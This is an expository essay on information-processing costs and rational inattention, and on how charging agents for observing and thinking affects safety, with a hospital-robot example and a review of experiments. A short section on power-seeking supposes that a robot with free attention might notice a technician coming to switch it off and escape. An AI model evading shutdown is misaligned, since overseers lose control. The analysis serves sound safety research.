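# Information-processing costs and the safety of capable agents

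## What it means to charge an agent for thinking and observing

An information-processing cost is any penalty an agent incurs, or limited resource it uses up, when it observes or computes. Every real agent faces some of these costs, since sensors draw power, search takes time, and a language model writes out its reasoning one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. A designer can also add a cost on purpose by subtracting a charge from the agent's objective, capping its computation, or penalising long reasoning during training. Economists use the idea to explain why people overlook readily available facts. In AI, designers usually add these costs to save money, but they may also change how the agent behaves. An agent that observes and thinks less might also acquire fewer resources and take fewer risks, or it might just miss things.

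### Agents, rewards and quantities of information

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe an agent abstractly as a mapping from everything it has perceived so far to an action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error, such a mapping is called a *policy*. A *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the agent's objective is to collect as much reward as it can on average. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

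A hospital delivery robot reaches a fork where an obstacle blocks either the left or the right corridor, with equal probability. The robot earns a reward of 10 if it picks the free corridor and nothing otherwise. Three quantities from information theory measure how much there is to know and how much the robot finds out. *Information complexity is computable* (2015) gives their standard definitions concisely.

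*Entropy*, $H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)}$, measures uncertainty. Logarithms to base 2 give it in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. The position of the robot's obstacle has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. If the obstacle were on the left 99 times in 100, the entropy would drop to 0.06 nats, because there would be little left to learn.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: $I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A|B)$. Suppose the robot has a smudged camera that identifies the correct side nine times in ten. A glance reduces the robot's uncertainty from 0.69 nats to 0.33, so it provides about 0.37 nats of information.

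*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution departs from another: $D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. It is used to charge an agent for departing from its default policy, π0, which is how the agent acts without gathering information or thinking. The charge depends on the default as well as the final behaviour. If the robot turns left half the time by default, and after some thought turns left with probability 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If it turns left only once in a hundred times by default, the same final behaviour gives a divergence of 3.8 nats, about ten times as much.

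The value 0.37 appeared twice because mutual information is itself an average KL divergence, measured from the agent's behaviour in each situation to its behaviour averaged over all situations. Charging for observation is therefore closely related to charging for leaving a default. With mutual information, the default is the agent's own average behaviour, while a plain KL charge can use any default the designer picks, good or bad.

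### Looking is one expense and computing is another

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing "economic man", who knows everything relevant and calculates without effort, with a chooser whose behaviour fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms really have. This chooser searches until it finds an option that is good enough and then stops, a procedure now known as satisficing. In chess, eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow something like 10²⁴ lines of play. Simon cut the number to examine to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly winning positions. The term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957.

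The two limits differ even in simple cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes a puzzle from the statistician L. J. Savage about a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. There is nothing to observe, since the definition of π already fixes the digit, yet a perfectly rational bettor would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Similarly, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) notes that an enemy's encrypted messages, once intercepted, have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also criticizes the standard measures for assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. A charge on mutual information alone therefore doesn't cover computation. An agent under such a charge could receive one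 short coded message and then spend a month breaking it at no additional charge.

Later work mostly took up one limit or the other. One way to account for limited computing is to subtract the cost of thinking from the value of the decision, which the statistician I. J. Good called "type II" rationality. This leads to a regress, because working out how much to think also takes thinking. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) explains that utility minus thinking costs is just another objective, and maximising it has its own costs, which are usually larger. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising the program instead of each decision. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment, and its designer does the optimising beforehand. They contrast this with a chess program that always finds the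 right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Christopher Sims (2003) modeled a decision-maker whose actions depend on its observations only through a channel of finite capacity, which limits how much information can get through at a time. In the theory of rational inattention, a decision-maker chooses what to notice by weighing the value of information against its cost. This is the cost of digesting information that is already available, which *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) distinguishes from the cost of finding out something nobody knows yet. Stepping outside to see whether it's raining and running a clinical trial can each yield one bit, so counting bits doesn't help in deciding whether to do either.

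Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, offered a single formula meant to cover resources of every sort. Their example is an antelope that would be dead before it had compared all its escape routes. The antelope's best behaviour p maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,D(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

which is expected utility minus a KL charge for moving away from the default p₀. When β is very large, thought is nearly free and the agent picks the best option every time. As β falls to zero, the agent simply does whatever its default dictates.

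Ortega and colleagues use a model of search to derive the link between computation and departure from a default. An agent draws options at random until it finds an acceptable one, and the cost is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of the expected number of draws. If one option in a thousand is acceptable, the cost is 6.9 nats. If only one in a million is acceptable, the cost is 13.8 nats, so a thousand times the work only doubles the cost. The formula is a reasonable model of effort, but it does not directly measure computation, because its scale is logarithmic and its derivation assumes blind search through options with no structure to exploit. A planner with a clever algorithm could move far from its default with little computation.

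### A price, a budget and a training penalty

Whatever the designer decides to make costly, there remains the matter of how to impose the cost.

The agent maximises expected reward minus λ times the information it uses, where λ, the price of information, is the reward it gives up for one more nat. At λ = 5, the robot's glance through the smudged camera raises its expected reward by 4 and carries a penalty of 1.8, so it looks. At λ = 12, the penalty is 4.4 and the glance isn't worth it. If the robot could choose a blurrier look, which uses less information, it would still take one at λ = 12 and would end up in the free corridor about 70% of the time.

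A *budget* is a fixed limit, such as a cap on nats or tokens. In a one-off decision, it makes little difference whether the designer uses a budget or a price. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) explains that a capped agent behaves like a priced one whose λ adjusts until the cap just binds. Elsewhere the choice matters, because under a budget, attention to one thing comes at the expense of another. The same review cites a model of financial contagion in which investors have a fixed stock of attention. When one market is in trouble, they shift attention to it from a healthy one, which spreads the shock between unrelated markets. Under a constant price per nat, they would add attention instead of shifting it, and the markets would stay independent.

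Whether the agent knows about its budget also matters. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that runs out of resources without warning and must commit to what it has so far. To an outside observer, the result can look like a deliberate trade between quality and effort, though the agent made no such trade. Language models can be cut off in a similar way in practice. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method in which software ends a model's reasoning at a preset length by inserting a marker, or prolongs it by inserting the word "Wait". Small models sometimes kept correcting themselves after the prompt for a final answer, until the budget ran out mid-sentence. *L1* (2025) instead trains a model to keep to a length given in its instructions. On mathematics problems, this model beat forced cut-offs by up to 20 percentage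 points under identical conditions.

A *training penalty* affects an agent's behaviour indirectly, through the habits it instils. For language models it is usually a length penalty, a term in the training reward that favours shorter reasoning; *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classes it as a soft constraint. The penalty no longer applies once training ends, and the habits that remain need not resemble a sensible weighing of costs. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, measured this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model's internal confidence in its answer typically levelled off after about 1,650 tokens, but its reasoning ran to about 3,700. Training with a length penalty trimmed the longest chains of reasoning but did not teach the model to stop when its confidence levelled off. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026),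 on a model that suggests search queries, gives a reason to expect such problems. A length penalty rewards a short chain of reasoning whether the case was easy or the model guessed something popular without using its input.

Developers can also impose budgets during training. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models three problems at a time with a shared allowance of 5,120 tokens. They rewarded correct answers in the required format and applied no per-token penalty. In their comparison, training with an explicit length penalty collapsed into truncated, wrong answers, while training with the shared allowance stayed stable. The models still used fewer tokens when given single problems with ample room. A 4-billion-parameter model used 16 to 32% fewer tokens and scored higher on all five benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40 to 63% fewer but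 lost accuracy on two of the five. Yang and colleagues conclude that constraints are fundamentally better than penalties. Two small models are thin evidence for such a general claim, but the comparison does show that the method used to encourage brevity can affect whether training succeeds.

For this reason, a result about one form of cost is only a hypothesis about the others. A theorem about a priced agent assumes that the agent skips exactly what is least worth knowing. An interrupted agent skips whatever it hadn't reached yet, and a penalised model skips whatever its training discouraged. A proof that a priced planner avoids some danger is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot trained to be brief will avoid it too, until someone tests the chatbot.

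### Three questions about safety

A charge for thinking and observing can reduce power-seeking only where an agent would have sought power without it. Power-seeking means choosing actions that keep more future outcomes within the agent's reach, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. The worry rests on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal, so that agents with very different goals would all pursue it. The strength of this thesis is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues establish it in the form that the case for catastrophe requires. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts part of the idea but proves that no suitable notion of power ranks all of an agent's options, and suggests that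 the thesis will predict behaviour best where near-absolute power is within reach. The charge may reduce power-seeking if taking power requires an elaborate departure from the agent's default behaviour. If the default behaviour already involves seeking power, the charge would discourage the agent from departing from it.

Information-processing costs don't make plans uniformly more cautious, to judge by a small saving problem in Sims's 2006 paper. People divide their wealth between two periods without knowing exactly how much they have. With perfect knowledge, they would spend half in the first. When information is costly, they save more than half on average, as a precaution against their own ignorance. But in the most common case, they spend more than half of what they turn out to have. The average is cautious because a minority saves a great deal. For a planner near a staircase, one would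 want to know the most common case as well as the average.

Charging an agent for information may create blind spots that others can exploit. These are situations in which the agent does not look or think, so its behaviour does not depend on the facts. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that an agent may consider only a single action when the cost of information is high enough or its prior belief is strong enough. Such an agent is exploitable if someone who knows how it saves effort can steer it or inflict predictable losses on it. Saving effort doesn't always help an opponent, however. Ortega and colleagues observe that an agent which inspects options in random order is safe from an adversary who would arrange them to defeat a fixed order of inspection.

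Calling an agent "safer" requires all three answers, because an agent can do well on any two and fail on the third. The hospital robot might never hoard charging points and always keep well clear of the stairs, but stop checking the badges of people who give it orders because the badges are nearly always genuine. It would score well on measures of power-seeking and caution, yet anyone with a forged badge could send it anywhere. If its attention were free and perfect, the robot would detect the forgery, but it might also notice the technician coming to switch it off and have time to get away.

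## How an agent decides what to ignore when attention is costly

A robot that has stopped checking badges may be working properly. If badges are nearly always genuine and each check takes attention, skipping the checks may be the policy with the highest net reward. The theory of rational inattention gives the exact conditions under which this happens.

### The objective and its solution

The agent begins with a prior probability μ(x) for each state x of the world, such as "the corridor is clear". It then chooses P(a|x), the probability of taking action a in state x, to maximise

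$$\sum_{x,a}\mu(x)\,P(a|x)\,U(a,x)\;-\;\lambda\, I(A;X).$$

The agent maximizes expected utility minus a penalty of λ for each nat of mutual information between state and action. An agent that acts the same way in every state incurs no penalty, because its actions carry no information about the state. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) uses this penalty to model a principal, someone who sets incentives for others. The principal ignores some of the available facts because the penalty for attending to them is too high.

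Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, prove that for an optimal agent, a cost on the link between state and action is the same as a cost on what the agent sees. If two different observations led to the same action, telling them apart would add cost without benefit. An optimal agent therefore holds the same belief whenever it takes a given action, so the action reveals everything it learned. Matějka and McKay also interpret the cost as proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the agent asks, if each question has the same fixed cost. The theory lets the agent ask any question, which a robot with one fixed camera can't do.

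Let P(a) be the frequency with which the agent takes action a, averaged over all states. Taking a slightly more often in state x adds utility at the rate U(a,x) and adds cost at the rate λ ln[P(a|x)/P(a)]. The cost is high for an action that the agent takes much more often in this state than it usually does. At the optimum, utility minus cost must come out equal for all the actions in use, since otherwise the agent would gain by shifting probability between them. Rearranging gives Matějka and McKay's solution:

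$$P(a|x)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{U(a,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{U(b,x)/\lambda}}.$$

The exponential favours whichever action is best in the actual state, while P(a) favours habitual actions. Ortega and Braun's antelope follows a similar formula, but falls back on a fixed default when thinking takes too much effort. This agent also chooses its habits, so when λ is very large it picks whichever action looked best at the outset. *On Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (2026) extends these results to continuous ranges of options.

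### Why some actions never happen and some facts go unchecked

If P(a) is zero, the formula makes P(a|x) zero in every state, however good the action would be there. This creates a difficulty, because any habit of always doing one thing satisfies the formula, including a terrible one. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, supply the missing test. As Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, states it, a policy that follows the formula is optimal if and only if every action a satisfies

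$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{e^{U(a,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{U(b,x)/\lambda}}\;\le\;1,$$

with equality for the actions that the agent sometimes takes.

The left-hand side measures what the agent would gain by starting to take action *a* with a small probability. That probability has to come from actions already in use, whose sums are exactly 1, so adding *a* is worthwhile only if its sum exceeds 1. If the sum is less than 1, the agent never takes *a* and has no reason to check facts that matter only to that action.

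Dean solves a case that resembles a search. Suppose that a robot must fetch a part from one of five storerooms, which hold it with probabilities of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%. The robot earns 1 if it picks the right room, and it can consult the stock records first at an information cost, with λ equal to 1. Dean's solution excludes rooms whose probability falls below a cutoff, which is about 19% here. The robot therefore never visits the last three rooms and learns nothing about them, although the part is in one of them 30% of the time. It reads the records just closely enough to choose between the first two rooms, and finds the part on 51% of its trips.

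In that case the agent ignores the options that look worst individually, but it doesn't always do so. Matějka and McKay consider a traveller choosing between two buses, each equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and a train that is worth ½ for certain. All three look equally good in advance. If the buses' speeds have a correlation of −0.5 and λ is 0.4, the traveller uses all its attention to work out which bus is faster and never takes the train, even though one time in eight both buses are slow and the train would have been better. So an agent can ignore the only option that carries no risk. Caplin and colleagues find that, outside simple settings, one has to examine the whole set of options together to know which ones the agent will consider.

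### A hazard in the corridor

In the simplest safety problem, a robot can either proceed down a corridor or stop. Proceeding yields a reward of 1 if the corridor is safe and −10 if there is a hazard, and stopping yields 0 either way. The hazard has prior probability p. If the robot couldn't look, its expected reward from proceeding would be (1−p) − 10p, so it would proceed whenever p was below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

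Take a robot that always proceeds and ask whether it should ever stop. Since P(proceed) is 1, the denominator in the test is e^{1/λ} in the safe state and e^{−10/λ} in the hazardous one. The numerator for "stop" is 1 in both. The robot is right never to look as long as

$$(1-p)\,e^{-1/\lambda}+p\,e^{10/\lambda}\le 1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\le\frac{1-e^{-1/\lambda}}{e^{10/\lambda}-e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

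At λ = 5 the fraction is 0.181/6.570, so the threshold is about 2.8%. At λ = 1 it is about 0.003%.

Now take a robot that always stops. The denominator is 1 in both states, and the numerators for "proceed" are e^{1/λ} and e^{−10/λ}. It is right never to look as long as

$$(1-p)\,e^{1/\lambda}+p\,e^{-10/\lambda}\le 1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p\ge\frac{e^{1/\lambda}-1}{e^{1/\lambda}-e^{-10/\lambda}}.$$

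At λ = 5 this is 0.221/1.086, or about 20%.

| Price of information (λ) | Always proceeds if p is below | Always stops if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 40% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 20 | 7.0% | 12% |

As λ grows, both thresholds approach 9.1%, and the robot looks less and less until it behaves like one that can't look. Only the ratio of payoffs to λ matters, so multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as cutting λ from 5 to 1.

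The same λ can make the robot careless about rare hazards and too cautious about common ones. At λ = 5 and p = 2%, it walks into every hazard it meets. At p = 25%, it refuses every trip, although three corridors in four are clear. A robot that couldn't look would refuse these trips too, and λ = 5 has the same effect because it deters the robot from inspecting corridors to find the clear ones. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the carelessness about rare hazards to explain why people and governments prepare too little for financial crises and pandemics. Anyone who knows the payoffs, λ and p can compute the robot's thresholds, including an opponent who could exploit them.

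When p is between the thresholds, the robot looks, but never well enough to be sure. Its beliefs when it acts equal the thresholds themselves. At λ = 5, the chance of a hazard is 2.8% whenever it proceeds and 20% whenever it stops, whatever p was to begin with. Dean calls this property locally invariant posteriors. A change in p alters only how often the robot ends up with each belief. At p = 10%, it proceeds on 64% of the safe occasions and 16% of the hazardous ones. It uses 0.043 nats, which reduces its payoff by 0.21 and leaves a net gain of about 0.20 per trip. Without looking, it would have stopped and gained nothing.

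Removing hazards can therefore increase the accident rate. At p = 10%, the robot enters a hazard on 1.6 trips in every 100. If the hospital removes three-quarters of its hazards, p falls to 2.5%, and the robot stops looking and enters a hazard on 2.5 trips in every 100. The accident rate peaks at the lower threshold, where the corridors are just safe enough for the robot to stop paying attention.

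The lower threshold depends heavily on the hazard's severity. At λ = 5, raising the loss from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold from 2.8% to about one in 2.7 billion. It falls this far because, under mutual information, watching for something that almost never happens has a very low information cost. When p is one in a million, there are only about 0.000015 nats to learn, and learning them all has an information cost of 0.000074. That is more than the expected loss of 0.00001 when the hazard's loss is 10, but less than the expected loss of 0.0001 when it is 100. On this theory, an agent with costly attention neglects rare, moderate dangers but keeps watching for rare catastrophes, provided that its utility function reflects how bad they are.

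A designer can also get the robot to inspect without lowering λ, by giving it another action. Matějka and McKay show that adding an option can make an agent start gathering information and then choose an existing option that it had always ignored. Suppose that the robot at λ = 5 and p = 2% gains a third action, "report", with a payoff of 10 if there is a hazard and −1 if there isn't. The test sum for reporting is 0.98e^{−0.4} + 0.02e^{4}, or about 1.7. This exceeds 1, so always proceeding is no longer optimal and the robot begins to inspect.

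All these results assume that the robot's p is correct. A robot that always proceeds will discover that its p is too low when it has accidents, but one that always stops gets no evidence about the corridor, so a p that is too high could persist indefinitely.

### Other ways of pricing information

The reassuring result about catastrophes depends almost entirely on using mutual information as the cost. Mutual information assigns a lower cost to the same inspection when hazards are rare, even though a camera draws the same power whether they are rare or common.

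Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, start from constant marginal costs instead. Two independent inspections cost the sum of their separate costs, so telephoning 100 customers costs ten times as much as telephoning 10. An inspection that works only half the time costs half as much. With some technical conditions, these assumptions force the cost into the form

$$\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}\,D(\mu_i\,\|\,\mu_j),$$

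where μ_i is the distribution of readings that the agent would get in state i, and β_ij is the difficulty of rejecting state j when the truth is i. The prior doesn't appear. Under mutual information, by contrast, settling a fifty-fifty question never costs more than 0.69λ, no matter how many readings the agent takes.

In the corridor, if β is about 0.086 in both directions, the robot again ignores hazards with a probability below 2.8% when the loss is 10. Raising the loss to 100 lowers this threshold only to about 0.28%, a factor of ten rather than the many millions seen with mutual information. If a hazard has a probability of one in a thousand, this robot doesn't look for it and loses 100 when it is present, whereas the mutual-information robot would have looked.

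It matters which cost better describes a given agent. Sims modeled the cost of processing information that is already available, such as a reader's effort with a newspaper, whereas Pomatto and colleagues model the cost of producing it, such as the newspaper's own work. The second model better fits a robot that incurs a cost for every sensor reading, and the first better fits an agent with all the records already in its memory.

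The cost functions also differ in how they treat certainty. Under mutual information, perfect knowledge has a finite cost, but the agent never chooses to acquire it. The marginal information cost of raising P(a|x), λ ln[P(a|x)/P(a)], goes to minus infinity as P(a|x) approaches zero, so allowing a tiny chance of error always reduces the information cost by more than it increases the expected penalty. However large the penalty, a robot that sometimes proceeds will sometimes proceed into a hazard. Pomatto and colleagues instead assume that no experiment can completely rule out a state.

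In *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, Csaba (2021) proposes a family of information costs, called alpha-mutual information, under which an agent may learn some events with certainty. It replaces the KL divergence inside mutual information with the Rényi divergence, a generalisation with an adjustable parameter α. Ordinary mutual information is the limit as α approaches 1. When α is above 1, the saving from tolerating a last trace of doubt stays finite, so a large enough penalty can outweigh it. With α = 2, a unit information cost of 2 and p = 10%, the robot's best policy is to proceed on about 63% of safe occasions and on no hazardous ones. With ordinary mutual information at the same unit cost, it proceeds on 83% of safe occasions and 2% of hazardous ones. The α = 2 robot makes fewer trips, partly because any given observation costs more as α rises, but it proceeds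 only when it is certain that the way is clear.

Csaba also traces the exponential response to severity to the cost function. Under mutual information, a given increase in an action's payoff has the same proportional effect on the odds in the agent's beliefs, whether the initial payoff difference was a dollar or a million dollars. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, extend the choice formula and the test for unused actions to a much broader class of costs. Under some of these costs, an agent's accuracy responds far less sharply to the stakes.

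Mutual information also takes no account of how similar things look. Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, gives the example of a screen with 100 balls, of which 40, 49, 51 or 60 are red. The agent can accept a bet that wins a prize if most of the balls are blue and loses the same amount if most are red. Under mutual information, it accepts just as often with 49 red balls as with 40, because the payoffs are the same and distinguishing the two cases would use attention for no gain. People in laboratory experiments do not behave this way. The equivalent prediction for the robot is that it detects a film of clear water on the floor as reliably as an open stairwell, provided that both carry a penalty of 10.

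This leaves out *perceptual distance*, the idea that states should be harder to tell apart when they resemble each other. Pomatto and colleagues account for it by making the difficulty β_ij proportional to 1/(i−j)² when the states are measurements. Telling whether a gap is one centimetre too narrow is then 100 times as difficult as telling whether it is ten centimetres too narrow, for the same strength of evidence. Bloedel and colleagues group similar states into "nests", and their agent first learns which nest it is in, then tries to distinguish the states inside it. Under either model, the robot's errors concentrate on hazards that resemble safe conditions, and a single value of p no longer determines what it will miss.

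Walker-Jones also considers an investor choosing between two equally promising businesses, a local one that is easy to investigate and a foreign one that is hard to investigate. A rational investor mostly studies the local business, and so tends to buy it if both are good and the foreign one if both are bad. A robot choosing between a well-lit corridor and a dark one would have the same bias. If both were dangerous, it would notice the danger in the lit corridor and tend to take the dark one.

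Even whether there is a region where the agent never looks depends on how the designer sets its information costs. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) models an agent that also faces an information cost for learning what its options are. This agent never completely rules out any option it might come across, even one that is worse in every state. The choice formula has the same form, but it replaces the agent's habit P(a) with a blend of P(a) and a fixed reference distribution. At one extreme of the model, only the fixed distribution remains.

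If a designer penalizes the robot's KL divergence from a fixed default policy, π0, the formula is the same as at that extreme. With λ = 5 and a default that proceeds half the time, the robot enters 12% of hazards and 55% of safe corridors, whether hazards occur on one trip in ten or one in a million. The robot no longer ignores hazards because they are rare, but it refuses 45% of safe trips. If the default proceeds 99% of the time, the robot accepts 99% of safe trips but enters 93% of hazards.

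## What experiments show about costly attention

Cost functions differ in when they predict an agent will stop looking for information, and choosing among them requires data. Nobody can observe attention directly, so economists infer it from people's mistakes.

### Reading attention from choices

Caplin and Dean (2014, journal version 2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out what choices must look like if they come from optimal attention under some cost, whatever its form. Their method requires *state-dependent choice data*, a record of how often someone takes each action in each state of the world. For the corridor robot, this would be the share of safe corridors it enters and the share of hazardous ones. From these shares and the prior, an observer can calculate how likely a hazard is when the robot proceeds, which is the robot's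 average belief when it takes that action.

Optimal attention implies two conditions on such data. The first, *no improving action switches*, means that nobody could do better by always replacing one action with another. The robot violates this condition if a fifth of the corridors it enters are hazardous. With payoffs of 1 for entering a safe corridor and −10 for entering a hazardous one, it would do better to stop every time it now proceeds.

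The *no improving attention cycles* condition compares behaviour across several decision problems. Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states. In problem A, a correct answer earns 10 in one state and 20 in the other. In problem B, it earns 10 in either state. Suppose someone is right two-thirds of the time in A and three-quarters of the time in B. They earn 10 on average in A and 7.5 in B, or 17.5 in total. If they looked at A as carefully as they now look at B, and vice versa, they would earn 17.9. This swap leaves the total cost of attention unchanged because it uses the same two ways of looking, so no cost function could make the original behaviour optimal.

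Caplin and Dean prove that data satisfying both conditions fit some cost function, provided that the cost is subtracted from the reward. Researchers can therefore use the conditions to test rational inattention in general, without assuming that the cost depends on mutual information. In Caplin and Dean's experiments, people learned more when rewards rose, and focused on the distinctions that mattered most to their earnings.

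### People respond to rewards, but slowly

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018; final version 2023) reports four experiments with students in New York. Each subject saw a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose an action whose payoff depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could be right every time, but only a few people did. In the first two experiments, subjects earned "probability points", each of which raised their chance of winning a cash prize by one percentage point, so the researchers didn't have to guess how much people value different sums of money.

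The first experiment, with 28 subjects, tested whether attention adjusts at all. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls. Subjects could take 50 points for certain or choose option b, which was worth slightly more than 50 points if there were 51 red balls and considerably less if there were 49. They had little reason to look closely. Dean and Neligh then added option c, which gave 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. With c available, subjects chose b in the 51-ball state 56% of the time, up from 28%. If attention were fixed, adding c could not have increased choices of b. The corridor robot likewise began to inspect when it gained the action "report".

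In the second experiment, 52 subjects guessed whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. Here the second condition requires only that accuracy never falls as the reward rises. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, and 81% of subjects showed no significant violation of either condition. These results support the theory, but the test for individuals was lenient because it counted subjects as consistent with the theory unless their violations were statistically significant.

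Mutual information makes a much more specific prediction, which failed. In this task, the log odds of a correct answer should equal the reward divided by λ. Accuracy of 67% at 5 points implies that λ is about 7 points per nat. With that λ, accuracy at 40 points should have been 99.7%, but it was 71%. Accuracy at 95 points implies a λ of about 86.

Averaging exaggerates this gap, because the group included people who guessed at every reward level and people who were nearly perfect at every level. But individuals' accuracy also rose too slowly as rewards increased. Dean and Neligh compared pairs of reward levels for each person, and accuracy rose significantly less than mutual information predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons and significantly more in 8.

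If the cost of attention is λ times mutual information, the marginal cost of accuracy is λ times the log-odds of being right, so it is only about 1.6 times as high at 75% accuracy as at 67%. Subjects should have responded to a nineteenfold increase in reward by raising their accuracy well above 75%. To fit the observed averages, marginal cost would have to rise about nineteenfold between 67% and 75% accuracy. Dean and Neligh therefore tried cost functions with an extra parameter that controls how steeply marginal cost rises. One replaces Shannon entropy with a generalised entropy, and another raises mutual information to a power.

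The fourth experiment tested for perceptual distance, meaning that similar states are harder to tell apart. Its 23 subjects earned $10 for correctly saying whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50. Each additional ball away from 50 raised the chance of a correct answer by about three percentage points, whereas a cost based on mutual information predicts no difference in accuracy. To account for this, Dean and Neligh grouped neighbouring states together and let the cost of distinguishing two states depend on how many groups they share. The models that fit best combine these groups with one of the two steeper costs. Since Dean and Neligh chose such models to fix known failures and gave them extra parameters, the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction that could have failed.

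The third experiment bears most directly on blind spots. For $10, its 54 subjects had to tell 47 red balls from 53, after learning that one answer had a prior probability of 50, 60, 75 or 85%. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time when they give that answer at even odds. According to the theory, they should stop looking and always give it once its prior probability exceeds 70%. Only about 30% of the subjects who should have stopped looking gave that answer in all 50 rounds, compared with 0 to 13% of those who should have kept looking. So people do seem to stop looking when one answer is likely enough, but the threshold isn't sharp. Generalised entropy doesn't explain this, because it implies the same sharp threshold.

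### A price or a budget

Under Sims's original model, in which capacity is fixed, people can redirect their attention when the stakes change but can't increase it.

In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Caplin, Martin and colleagues developed a test of whether people's capacity for attention is fixed. If it is, people could learn as much for a low reward as they do for a high one, so nobody should be able to earn more in one problem by using the attention they gave to another. In Dean and Neligh's second experiment, people earned 3.34 points on average when the reward was 5, but would have earned about 3.55 with the attention they gave when it was 40. In simple guessing tasks like this one, the test is whether accuracy is the same at every reward.

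Caplin, Martin and colleagues applied it to existing data from five tasks, including one by Caplin, Csaba, Leahy and Nov in which subjects judged whether a display contained more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes.

| Task | Choices | Fixed capacity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 or 51 red balls | 10,400 | Rejected | below 0.01 |
| Three or four correct equations out of seven | 5,500 | Not rejected | 0.38 |
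| More seven- or nine-sided shapes | 32,560 | Rejected | below 0.01 |
| Number of dots, from 38 to 42 | 8,100 | Rejected | below 0.01 |
| Size of an angle, from 35° to 55° | 8,100 | Not rejected | 0.54 |

The equations provide little evidence, since subjects were already right more than 80% of the time at the lowest reward. Dewan and Neligh (2020) used both the dots and the angles to estimate people's information cost functions. At the optimum, the marginal cost of accuracy equals the reward for it, so they could infer the cost from how accuracy changed with the reward. Their 81 subjects did each task 100 times, for rewards of 1 to 100 probability points towards a prize of $10 or $20. Accuracy in counting dots rose substantially with the reward, but accuracy in judging angles barely changed. People can recount dots, but looking at an angle for longer doesn't help much.

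Whether people take in more information when the stakes rise or have a fixed limit depends on the task. Similarly, raising a robot's penalty for an accident can make it look more carefully at an obstacle that a second camera pass would reveal, but it won't help if the camera can't resolve the obstacle.

### Forecasting blind spots

All this assumes that people know what attention costs them. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, tested this assumption by asking people how much they would pay to make a task easier. According to the theory, if an easier version raises someone's accuracy from 70 to 90%, each extra dollar of reward should raise the amount they would pay for it by about 20 cents. In every experiment, people would pay more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than the theory predicts. Practice and feedback didn't necessarily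 correct the error. People may therefore misjudge their own attention costs, and if they do, even the right cost function won't predict all their blind spots.

From these experiments, we can predict roughly where a person's blind spots will be, because people overlook more when little is at stake and when the states they must distinguish look alike. But the exact thresholds from the mutual-information formula are unreliable, especially its reassuring prediction that an agent will miss a catastrophe only if it is extremely rare. If the corridor robot responded to stakes as weakly as Dean and Neligh's subjects, it would miss severe hazards far more common than the formula's threshold of one in 2.7 billion. This is an extrapolation, since their experiments involved small prizes and the rarer state never had a probability below about 15%. Individuals also differed so much that an accurate forecast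 for one agent would need data on that agent.

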